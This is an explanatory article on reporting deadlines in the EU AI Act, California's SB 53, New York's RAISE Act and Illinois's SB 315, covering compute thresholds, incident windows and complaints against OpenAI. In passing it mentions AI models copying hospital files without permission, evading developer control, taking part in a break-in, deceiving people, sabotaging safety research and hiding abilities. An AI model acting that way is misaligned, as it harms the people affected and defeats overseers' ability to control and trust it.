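# Reporting deadlines in frontier AI laws: the EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

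## The laws and the parts of a reporting deadline

A reporting deadline in AI law is the last date on which the developer of an AI model may lawfully publish a given piece of information or send it to a regulator. The deadlines here concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Four laws set them: the European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. None of the four requires developers to get official approval before releasing a model, so officials depend heavily on what developers report. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for future policy, since the companies hold much of the technical expertise.

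### The four laws

The EU AI Act's reporting deadlines for frontier models come from its part on general-purpose models, which applies to providers, the companies that place such models on the EU market. Providers of a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk" have the heaviest duties. According to *Article 51* in the European Commission's consolidated text of the Act, a model falls into this category if it has "high impact capabilities". The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it, exceeds 10^25. The Commission can also decide to put a model in this category.

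Providers' duties began on 2 August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. For models released before that date, providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Since 2 August 2026 the Commission, acting through its AI Office, has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, order corrective measures and impose fines, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Amendments in 2026 postponed part of the Act, but Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) describes the delay as applying to "high-risk" AI systems, which are covered by a separate branch of the law.

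California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. This threshold is ten times the EU's. A "large" frontier developer, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Every frontier developer must report incidents and publish basic facts about each new model. Large ones must also publish a frontier AI framework (a document on how the company assesses and limits catastrophic risk) and send summaries of certain risk assessments to the state.

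The fines in SB 53 apply only to large frontier developers. A smaller company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations has the same 15 days to report an incident, but the act provides no fine if it reports late. The New York and Illinois laws also provide no fine when a smaller developer reports an incident late.

New York's RAISE Act borrows California's definitions almost word for word. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* limits the law to models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York, and exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the final version cut the maximum fines to a tenth of their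 original size. A first violation can now cost a developer $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one $3 million instead of $30 million. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the Department of Financial Services has opened registration for large developers, and that Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the act on 17 November.

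Illinois was the third state to enact a frontier AI law. Its House passed SB 315 by 110 votes to none in May 2026, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, and Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it on 6 July. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the first state law to require independent safety audits of frontier models. The law takes effect on the same day as New York's, but it does not require the audits or the published framework until 2028, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

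| Law | Whom it binds | Effective dates | Enforcer | Maximum fine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act (general-purpose models) | Providers of general-purpose models; extra duties for models with systemic risk (presumption above 10^25 operations) | Duties from 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026; older models by 2 August 2027 | European Commission, through the AI Office | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
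| California SB 53 | Frontier developers (above 10^26 operations); extra duties above $500 million in revenue | 1 January 2026 | California Attorney General | $1 million per violation, large developers only |
| New York RAISE Act | As in California, for models with a link to New York | 1 January 2027 | New York Attorney General; an office in the Department of Financial Services for company filings | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one, large developers only; $1,000 a day for a missing company filing |
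| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 | Illinois Attorney General; the state emergency management agency for company filings | As in New York |

The gap between the European and American fines widens with company size. The European percentage exceeds €15 million once turnover passes €500 million. A provider with a turnover of €10 billion could owe the Commission €300 million, while a first violation in any of the three states would cost it at most $1 million.

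### Five parts of a deadline

A reporting deadline has a starting event, a reporting window, a recipient, required content and a sanction for lateness.

The starting event is what the time limit is counted from, such as the discovery of an incident. The reporting window is the time between that event and the last moment the developer can lawfully report. Most windows last for some number of hours or days after the event, but a few have no length. In California, for example, a developer must publish its report on a new model by the time it deploys the model. One European window runs backwards from the event, because a document is due two weeks before a launch, so the developer must know its launch date to know its deadline.

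A developer publishes its report on a new model on its own website. Incident reports go to a government office, and all three states exempt them from their public records laws. Illinois requires developers to send each incident report to both the emergency management agency and the Attorney General.

How short a reporting deadline can reasonably be depends on what the report must contain. New York's company filing lists names, addresses, major owners and contact persons, but nothing about any model, so a developer can prepare it at any time. An incident report needs the date, a short plain description and the reasons the event qualifies. A developer can write that within days, and the states let it file an amended report when it learns more. A full account of why a model misbehaved could take months.

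The sanction for a late report in the three states is a fine that depends on the severity of the violation, up to the cap. Only the penalty for a missing company filing in New York and Illinois grows at a fixed daily rate. At $1,000 a day, a year's delay would cost $365,000. The European Commission must consider an infringement's duration, nature and gravity when it sets a fine, and it can fine only intentional or negligent infringements (European Commission, *Article 101*). Some European deadlines have weaker backing because they come from the Code of Practice, which is voluntary. Providers can sign it to show that they comply with the Act, or they can prove compliance by other means.

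The starting event can matter more than the number of days, which attracts the most attention of the five parts. Suppose that an AI agent copies files from a hospital's network without permission. The developer's monitoring software raises an alert on 1 March, and by 4 March the engineers have read enough of the logs to believe that their model did it. A full investigation confirms this on 15 April. Country A gives developers 15 days from the point of reasonable belief, so the report is due by 19 March. Country B allows only 72 hours, but counts them from confirmation, so the report is due by 18 April. Country B's window is one fifth as long, but its report is due 30 days later. A slower investigation would delay that date further, and the developer decides how fast to investigate.

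City & State New York (2025) reported that New York's negotiators bargained over both the length of the reporting window and whether a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred should be enough to start it.

### Where the deadlines fall in a model's life

A model goes through five stages. In planning, the developer decides how large the training run will be and secures the computing capacity for it. In training, the developer carries out that run and produces the model. In internal testing and use, the company's staff evaluate the model and may use it for work such as writing code. At release, the developer makes the model available to outsiders. The last stage, use by others, covers everything after release.

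The stages overlap in practice. Staff go on using a model after its release, and developers often train it further.

The EU term for releasing a model is "placing on the market", which means a provider making the model available in the Union for the first time. The term in the American laws is "deployment", which means making a model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Giving a model to an outside firm mainly for evaluation does not count as deployment, so a developer can have outsiders test a model for months without legally deploying it.

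The table places each deadline at the stage where it normally falls due.

| Stage | Report | Law | Latest lawful date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planning | Company filing (the "disclosure statement") | New York, Illinois | Before a large frontier developer develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state; renewal every two years in New York, every year in Illinois |
| Planning or training | Notice that a model meets the condition for systemic risk | EU | Two weeks after the model meets the condition, or after it becomes known that it will |
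| Training to release | Confirmed Safety and Security Framework | EU Code of Practice | Four weeks after the notice above, and at least two weeks before launch |
| Training to release | Unredacted copy of that framework | EU Code of Practice | Five business days after confirmation |
| Internal testing and use | Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | California, New York, Illinois | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
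| Release | Safety and Security Model Report | EU Code of Practice | Before release |
| Release | Transparency report | California, New York, Illinois | Before or at deployment |
| Mostly use by others | Serious incident report | EU Code of Practice | Two to fifteen days, depending on severity |
| Mostly use by others | Critical safety incident report | California | 15 days after discovery |
| Mostly use by others | Critical safety incident report | New York | 72 hours after a determination or a reasonable belief |
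| Mostly use by others | Critical safety incident report | Illinois | 72 hours after a reasonable belief |
| Mostly use by others | Warning of imminent danger to life or of serious injury | California, New York, Illinois | 24 hours after discovery |
| Any stage | Changed frontier AI framework, with reasons | California, New York, Illinois | 30 days after the change |
| Any stage | Summary and redacted copy of the independent audit | Illinois | 30 days after the developer receives the audit report |

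Two of these placements are rough. A company that has never trained a frontier model becomes a frontier developer only when it starts training one, so its first company filing may fall at the start of training instead of in planning. Incidents can also happen before release, and the states' reporting forms must include a question about whether an incident was associated with internal use.

### Model, decision or event

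The deadlines also have different triggers, which can be a property of the model, a decision by the developer, or an event in the world.

Only the EU's two-week notice depends on a property of the model. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the provider must notify the Commission once the model meets the condition for systemic risk, whether or not the provider has decided to release it. Training compute is a practical trigger because a developer can calculate it from its own plans and hardware, often before the run begins. But compute is only a rough measure of danger, and a provider may argue in its notice that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk. The American laws also use a compute figure, but to define their scope. Passing 10^26 operations brings a model under SB 53 but doesn't itself require a report to California.

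A developer's own decisions trigger most deadlines around release, as well as those for company filings and changed frameworks. The developer knows these dates in advance and can move them. It can also avoid some of them. For example, a developer that keeps a model in-house never has to publish a transparency report on it. The quarterly summary, which is due on a calendar date, partly fills this gap. But it covers "any assessment" of internal-use risk, so its content depends on what the developer chose to assess. That choice has limits, because a large developer's framework must describe how it assesses such risk, and the developer can be fined for not following the framework. The Illinois audit deadline fits least well among those triggered by a developer's decisions, because the law requires the audit and the 30 days start when the auditor delivers the report.

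Deadlines for reporting incidents depend on unscheduled events. Under the American laws, the reporting window begins when the developer discovers an incident or learns enough to believe that one has occurred, so the due date depends partly on how well the developer monitors its models. All three states also let members of the public report incidents directly, which means an official may hear of an incident from a victim before the developer's window has begun.

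## The EU's two-week notice for models above a compute threshold

The EU's two-week notice is the earliest report about a particular model that any of the four laws requires. A provider that plans a training run above 10^25 operations must normally give the notice before or soon after the run begins. Article 51 of the AI Act defines which general-purpose models have systemic risk, and Article 52 covers the notice, the provider's objections and the Commission's power to act on its own.

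### The presumption at 10^25 operations

A model has "high-impact capabilities" if it matches or exceeds the capabilities of the most advanced models. A company can rarely be sure of that before training, so the compute threshold lets it count operations instead. If training takes more than 10^25 operations, the burden is on the provider to show that its model lacks these capabilities.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) do not treat "high-impact capabilities" as a fixed level, so the capability test moves as models improve. The compute figure stays the same until the Commission changes it by delegated act, a legal measure it can adopt without reopening the whole law. Article 51 requires such a change when better algorithms or more efficient hardware have made the figure out of date. The Commission's consolidated text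 of 27 July 2026, which includes the 2026 amendments, still sets the threshold at 10^25.

### When the two weeks begin

Under Article 52, the notice is due "without delay", and no later than two weeks after the model meets the condition "or it becomes known that it will be met". The two weeks can therefore start when the training run crosses the threshold, or earlier, when the company knows that it will.

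Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* reproduces the passage of the Act's preamble that explains the earlier date. Training a general-purpose model takes considerable planning, and companies allocate the computing resources upfront, so they can know before training ends whether a model will pass the threshold. Early notice lets the AI Office anticipate a release and start talking to the provider. According to the recital, this is especially important for models planned for open-source release, because compliance measures may be harder to carry out once the model is public.

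Suppose a company plans a 100-day run on 20,000 chips, each delivering 4×10^14 useful operations per second. Together the chips perform 8×10^18 operations per second, so the run passes the EU threshold of 10^25 operations after 1.25 million seconds, or about 14.5 days. It would need about 145 days to pass the American threshold of 10^26. The company approves the run on 1 March and starts it on 1 April.

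| What starts the two weeks | Date | Notice due by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The company knows from its approved plan that the run will pass 10^25 | 1 March | 15 March |
| The company first estimates the run's compute on the day before training | 31 March | 14 April |
| The run passes 10^25 | 15 April | 29 April |

The 29 April date assumes that the two weeks start only when the model crosses the threshold. That would be hard to defend here, because anyone who read the approved plan on 1 March could work out that the run would use 6.9×10^25 operations, nearly seven times the threshold. The 14 April date is also doubtful, since the company already knew the number of chips and the length of the run when it approved the plan. The run ends on 10 July below 10^26 operations, the threshold in California, New York and Illinois. Unless later fine-tuning makes up the difference, the model is presumed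 to carry systemic risk in the EU but is not a frontier model in those three states.

Crossing the threshold matters more when a company could not have foreseen it. A company might plan a model at 9×10^24 operations, below the threshold, and decide some months later to add a round of reinforcement learning that needs another 2×10^24. The Commission treats later work by the same provider as part of the same model's development, so the total is 1.1×10^25. The two weeks then run from when the company can see that the extra training will take the model over the threshold.

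### Estimating compute in advance

The July 2025 guidelines ask providers to estimate a model's total training compute before starting the large pre-training run, the main run that builds a model's general abilities. If the estimate is above 10^25, the provider should notify within two weeks. If it is below, the provider should keep tracking actual and expected compute through the rest of training and the model's life. The standard is whether the provider can reasonably foresee that the model is reasonably likely to meet the threshold. The Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, but they do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

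A provider may choose its own method of estimation. The European Commission describes two. The hardware-based one is

C = N × L × H × U

where C is the training compute, N the number of chips, L the length of use in seconds, H each chip's theoretical peak speed and U the share of that peak the chips achieve on average. In the example above, 4×10^14 is H multiplied by U. One of the Commission's own calculations uses a peak of 9.89×10^14 operations per second for Nvidia's H100 chip, so the example corresponds to H100s running at about 40% of their peak.

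The other method estimates training compute from the model's design. For some large language models, compute is approximately 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters would reach 10^25 operations after training on about 16.7 trillion tokens.

The Commission accepts an estimate that the provider believes to be accurate within 30%. A company that estimates 8×10^24 operations in good faith may therefore end up using 1.04×10^25, which is above the threshold. It would have had no reason to notify the Commission before training, but it would have to do so once it could see from its records that the run would exceed the threshold.

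As a general rule, providers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. This includes compute spent generating private synthetic data, even data they discard. A provider that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 counts the compute used to generate all 100. Providers can leave out safety evaluations, failed experiments and the training of separate reward models. In distillation, where a new model learns from the outputs of an existing "parent" model, they can also leave out the compute used to train the parent.

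The notice can be short, and two weeks is ample time to prepare it. The Commission wants the compute estimate to two significant figures (6.9×10^25 in the example) and a description of how the provider reached it.

### Objections, designation and reassessment

A provider that disputes its model's classification bears the burden of proof. It has to make its case in the notice, possibly before the model exists, so the guidelines allow forecasts of benchmark scores as evidence. The most natural argument is that the model will be less capable than the most advanced ones. Pointing to safeguards will not work, because in the Commission's view a model with good safeguards still has systemic risks that the provider must manage.

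Filing an objection does not suspend the provider's duties. If the Commission intends to reject the objection, the provider can first see a draft of the decision and respond. If the Commission accepts it, the extra duties end on the day the provider learns of the decision, though the provider must notify again if the facts change substantially. Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's answer, so a provider with a good case could remain subject to the extra duties for some time.

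The Commission can also classify a model without a notice, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a body of independent experts. This power covers models below 10^25 operations if their capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The criteria in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models* include the number of parameters, the size or quality of the training data, and compute. The Commission adds in its answers to common questions that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive.

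If the Commission designates a model that never met the condition for notice, the extra duties begin when the provider learns of the decision. If the provider should have notified the Commission but did not, the duties apply from the moment the model met the condition, so failing to notify does not legally delay them. The Commission can also fine the provider for the missing notice.

A provider whose model the Commission has designated on the Annex XIII criteria can request a reassessment six months after the decision at the earliest. The request must give objective and detailed reasons that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

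### Models that a company never means to release

It is an open question whether a company must notify the Commission of a model it intends to keep in-house. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before market placement from the Act. Article 3(63) excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping" before market placement from the definition of a general-purpose model. Under Article 3(3), a company becomes the provider of a general-purpose model only by placing it on the market.

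On the strict reading, a company that never releases a model does not have to give notice, however much compute it used. *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says the Act regulates only models placed on the EU market. Zhang Ying's Chinese legal commentary in Huxiu, *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), reads the definitions in much the same way but allows that there is room for argument. Zhang regards the result as a structural gap in a law designed around finished models.

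Applied literally, the strict reading would also eliminate notice during training for models headed for release, because no duty could arise before they were placed on the market. The words about a threshold that "will be met" would then have almost no effect. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of questions and answers that predates the guidelines, avoids this by extending the notice to the development of models "intended for" the market. The guidelines likewise call for notice from companies training a model that they intend to place on the market. In-house models are not covered by this wording, unless using a model internally counts as placing it on the market.

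Pistillo (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argues in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* that the Act's duties often apply to models used only inside a company. The argument relies on the Act's distinction between a model and an AI system, which combines a model with other components such as an interface. A company can put an AI system "into service" by supplying it for its own use in the Union. A model that writes code or runs experiments for staff needs tools and permissions, and adding them makes it part of a system. According to *Recital 97*, when a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model should count as placed on the market. The duties would then apply once staff started using it.

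Recital 97 has an exception for models used in purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. But under the same recital, models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". The European Commission therefore interprets the exception as covering only models without systemic risk. This is the best support for the broad reading, because it removes the internal-use exception for the models that Article 52 concerns.

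Pistillo also points out that, oddly, under the strict reading the Act would cover in-house systems built on weaker, specialised models but not those built on the most capable general-purpose ones.

The broad reading has weaknesses too. It depends heavily on a recital, which can help to interpret an article but cannot override it. The Act's definition of "putting into service" also requires use in the Union, so a model used only by staff in San Francisco may not qualify. Pistillo responds that the Act covers foreign providers when the output of their AI systems is used in the Union, for example when an American laboratory shares an internal system's research results with its European staff. However, that clause refers to AI systems, so further argument is needed to show that the provider must notify the Commission of the underlying model.

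Article 2(6) separately excludes models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Pistillo considers this exclusion narrow, since a model that also helps with the company's commercial products would not qualify.

Andrš also warns companies in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (*Lawfare*, 2026) against assuming that in-house models are out of scope. The issue became pressing after an internal OpenAI research model took part in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. Neither the strict nor the broad reading is clearly right, but the strict one is more convincing for a model that exists only as an experiment, and the broad one for a model that staff in Europe use every day.

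Even if the broad reading is correct, the due date is uncertain. Suppose that the company in the earlier example plans from the start to keep its model in-house, and that its European staff begin using it on 1 September. On the strict reading, the notice is never due. On the broad reading, it is still due by 15 March if planned internal use counts in the same way as a planned release. If the duties begin only with actual use, it is due by 15 September, two months after training has ended. Pistillo's view is that the Act does not cover research done before internal deployment, which favours the later date.

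Under the Commission's formula, the deadline also depends on what the company intends. A company that trains a model for internal research and later decides to sell access to it would presumably have to give notice within two weeks of that decision. An outsider would find it hard to tell when the company decided.

### What is known about notices so far

Little is known about how providers have used the procedure. Article 52 does not require anyone to publish a notice. The European Commission must publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets, but the article gives no date for the first list. It is unclear whether the Commission has published one yet, or whether any provider has notified late or failed to notify.

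The Commission expected the first notices within two weeks of 2 August 2025 (by 16 August) from companies that had trained, were training or were planning to train a model above the threshold for later release. When enforcement began almost a year later, providers that were still not complying could be fined.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties. Huxiu reports that more than 30 companies received requests, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and that the Commission did not publish the full list. The additional questions suggest that the AI Office already had a view of which companies had models with systemic risk. It could have formed that view from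 notices or from public estimates of training compute.

### Compute as a starting event

The main advantage of using compute as the trigger is that a company knows the figure before training begins, without testing the model or waiting for something to go wrong. Compute is also fairly easy to check, since two people with the same records should arrive at similar totals. A deadline that ran from the discovery of a dangerous capability would depend on how hard the company had looked for one.

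Compute measures what goes into training a model, and the European Commission calls it "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". Capabilities also only partly determine how dangerous a model is, because risk depends on how the model is used. The same model poses different risks as a chatbot and as an agent with access to a company's servers, although its training compute is the same.

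The threshold can miss capable models. Better training methods produce more capability from the same number of operations, and distillation can transfer much of a large model's ability to a smaller one whose own training stays under 10^25 operations. The Commission can designate such a model, but it must first discover the model and learn enough to apply the criteria, and by then the benefit of early notice has probably been lost.

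The threshold can also cover models that are no longer near the frontier. As chips become cheaper, more companies can afford a training run of 10^25 operations, while the most advanced models use far more. These companies can object, and the Commission considers how far a model exceeds the threshold. But they must prepare the objection, and they have the extra duties until the Commission agrees.

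For the notice alone, it would make sense to accept many unnecessary notices so as to miss few important models, because each notice takes little work to write. The Act makes this harder because passing 10^25 triggers both the notice and duties to assess risks, secure the model and report serious incidents, which take far more work. Raising the threshold would spare companies with ordinary models from those duties, but the Commission would lose early notice of some models it might want to watch. A law could instead set a low threshold for the notice and a higher one for the other duties.

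The notice tells the Commission that a large model is coming and roughly how much computation will go into it. It need not include safety findings, which the Code of Practice requires later, in the Model Report due when the model is placed on the market. The notice is useful because it gives officials time to prepare. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can now evaluate models before release. In the worked example, the Commission would receive the notice on 15 March, almost four months before training ended.

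## Reports due at release and on a fixed schedule

Developers report most of their safety findings when they release a model. Europe and the three states also impose duties on a fixed schedule, whether or not a company is about to release anything.

### California's transparency report

Under SB 53, a frontier developer must publish a transparency report on its website by the time it deploys a frontier model that is new or "substantially modified". The act's text in AGORA lists seven items that every frontier developer must include, none of which requires safety testing: the developer's website, a way for people to contact it, the model's release date, the languages the model supports, the kinds of output it produces (text or images, for example), its intended uses, and any general restrictions on its use.

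A large frontier developer must add summaries of the catastrophic risk assessments it carried out under its own framework, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, and anything else it did to follow the framework for this model.

"Catastrophic risk" has a narrow meaning in the act. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also take one of three forms:

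- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- With no meaningful human oversight, the model carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

A company that tested its model for biased hiring advice could leave the results out.

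The summaries have no minimum length. They can appear inside a system card, the document on capabilities and test results that AI companies commonly publish with a new model, so a company that already writes system cards may have little to add. Developers may redact a report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the kind of material they removed and why, as far as they can without defeating the purpose of the redaction, and keep the unredacted version for five years. A materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk is illegal unless the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances.

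### When a model counts as deployed

Giving even one outside user access to a frontier model counts as deployment. A company that lets one bank use the model for the bank's own work has deployed it, as has a company that puts it in a public chatbot or posts its weights for anyone to download. The act has no exemption for previews, so a limited early release to customers also requires a report.

The exception for outside evaluation can be hard to apply because it depends on the developer's "primary purpose" in sharing the model, and the act gives no test for which purpose is primary. For example, if 500 companies use a model in their business and send back bug reports, the developer is learning about the model while the companies are getting work out of it.

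It can also be hard to tell when a company has changed a released model enough to need a new report, because SB 53 does not define "substantially modified". A large developer must explain in its framework how it decides, so each largely sets its own standard. Smaller frontier developers do not have to write a framework, so they have no stated standard.

A dispute over a Google model shows how much can depend on what counts as a new or substantially modified model. On 12 February 2026, Google released an updated version of Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. It scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, while Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing safety evaluations applied, and later added that it had carried out further evaluations before launch. A week after the Deep Think release, it released Gemini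 3.1 Pro with its own model card. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog that tracks AI companies' safety policies, and presents the episode as a possible breach of Google's own framework, not of SB 53. If the inference is correct and the model was above SB 53's compute threshold, Google's report on it also came a week after deployment. Even on Google's account, SB 53 left Google to decide whether an update that more than doubled a score was a substantial modification.

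### A report that arrives with the model

A developer can publish the report on release day, so it doesn't have to show it to anyone outside the company before the model is available. The Attorney General's staff may therefore first read the report when customers are already using the model. If it shows that the company skipped a test required by its framework, the state can investigate and seek a fine. The company can still restrict or withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall weights that people have downloaded, so the timing matters most for open-weight releases.

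The deadline still gives a large developer a reason to finish its assessments by release day, when its summaries are due. The report is also a dated public statement that outsiders can compare with the developer's framework.

If the report were due two weeks before release, competitors would learn about the product sooner, and the company might have to revise the report after late changes to the model. The benefit would depend on what officials could do in that time. They could ask questions and perhaps embarrass the company into waiting, but SB 53 gives them no power to approve or block a release.

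### The European Model Report

The EU's counterpart is the Safety and Security Model Report. Providers that sign the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) agree to give the AI Office access to this report by the time they place the model on the market. The report is therefore due at about the same time as California's, but the two documents are very different.

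| | California's transparency report | The EU Code's Model Report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main reader | The public | The AI Office |
| Latest date | Deployment | Placing on the market, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report |
| Risk information | Summaries of assessments and their results, from large developers only | A detailed justification for accepting the risks, with all relevant evaluation results |
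| Redactions | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | Only what national security laws require |
| After release | A new report for a substantially modified version | Updates when the case for accepting the risks weakens |

In the Model Report, the provider must explain why it considers the model's risks acceptable, how much safety margin it allowed, and under what foreseeable conditions the explanation would no longer hold. For each relevant evaluation, the provider must include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs so that officials can judge the results for themselves. It must also attach any available reports from outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows, and describe how it plans to develop the model over the next six months. Small and medium-sized companies may give less detail.

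A provider can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim report without delay and the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. A provider that released a model on Monday 5 October 2026 would have until Monday 26 October. The interim report needs only the reasons for going ahead and any news about the wider risk landscape, such as a training technique that makes models much more capable. The AI Office could therefore receive the provider's conclusion three weeks before the test results behind it.

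The Code allows extra time only for delivering the report, and still requires a full risk assessment before the model goes on the market. The extra time is generous, given that the report's main value is in its evidence, but it is easier to justify for a provider that has finished its assessment and is still assembling several hundred pages of annexes.

The provider's Safety and Security Framework is the last document the AI Office must receive before launch, and it should arrive no later than about a week beforehand. It describes how the provider handles risk in general and doesn't have to include the new model's results.

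After release, the provider must update the Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risks has been materially undermined. New tools, further training, or a serious incident involving a similar model can all be grounds. The provider should complete the update "within a reasonable amount of time" and must then give the AI Office access within five business days. If a provider plans to release a version with new abilities that undermine its earlier justification, it must finish the new risk assessment and the updated report before release.

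The European report, which the public may never see, gives a regulator much more information than California's does. But a journalist or rival researcher can read California's report on the day the model is released. Outside readers like these made the 2026 complaints against OpenAI.

### What New York dropped

The first version of New York's RAISE Act required developers to adopt safety and security protocols before releasing a model and to provide them to the authorities, according to Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. It also required annual safety reviews. After pressure from the technology industry, the final version kept the duty to publish a safety plan but no longer required developers to do so before release. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repealed the original article and replaced it with a new one.

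New York kept a deadline at release. As in California, every frontier developer will have to publish a transparency report before or at deployment, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

The change may matter less than it seems. SB 53, which New York followed closely, sets no separate date for a large developer's first framework. It requires every large developer to write, publish and comply with one. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a frontier model, so the natural reading is that a company with enough revenue needs a framework well before its first release. An established developer will normally have one on its website already. A newcomer that released its first frontier model without a framework could argue that the legislature deliberately removed the requirement to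 have one by release, and the bill's history would give that argument some support.

### The Midas Project's complaints against OpenAI

The Midas Project has twice accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when releasing models. OpenAI had published a system card both times, and the disputes were about whether it had done what its own framework required.

The first complaint came in February 2026, days after OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. The model was the first that OpenAI had classified as "high" risk for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the company's system for rating dangerous capabilities. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework requires safeguards for such models, designed to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project alleged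 that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards.

OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the safeguards were needed only when high cyber risk was combined with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. OpenAI said that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, based on indirect tests and its own experts' opinion, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure it.

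The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not prove its model lacked the autonomy, because an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led benchmarks for completing tasks independently. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and found no ambiguity. Gallagher points out that OpenAI said in the introduction to its safety report that it was activating the associated safeguards, but acknowledged on page 29 that the measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

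The critics have the better argument about timing. OpenAI explained its reading of the framework in the report released with the model, so outsiders learned of it only once the model was in use. OpenAI could have clarified the rule beforehand, as the Midas Project said it should have. A court would have to decide whether the original wording was ambiguous, and Gallagher notes that no independent body can settle such a dispute before release.

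The second complaint, in September 2026, concerned a different document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI had published in May and designates as its framework under SB 53. It covers four categories of risk: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model. OpenAI uses numbered tiers to describe how dangerous a model's abilities are. According to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), the Midas Project alleged that the company had not published tiers for GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September, and counted this as at least three violations.

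OpenAI had instead rated the models under its Preparedness Framework, and had given GPT-6 Astra the highest rating, "critical", for cyber capabilities. But according to the Midas Project, that framework has no assessment for loss of control. OpenAI again said it was confident in its compliance. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, and the newer framework as an explanation of how its practices match legal requirements.

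In its newer framework, OpenAI writes that it estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable", but it never clearly commits to publishing a tier for every model, which helps it against the complaint. It also sets no tiers for harmful manipulation, calling its approach there exploratory, and SB 53 does not include manipulation among its three forms of catastrophic risk. The part of the complaint about manipulation is therefore weak.

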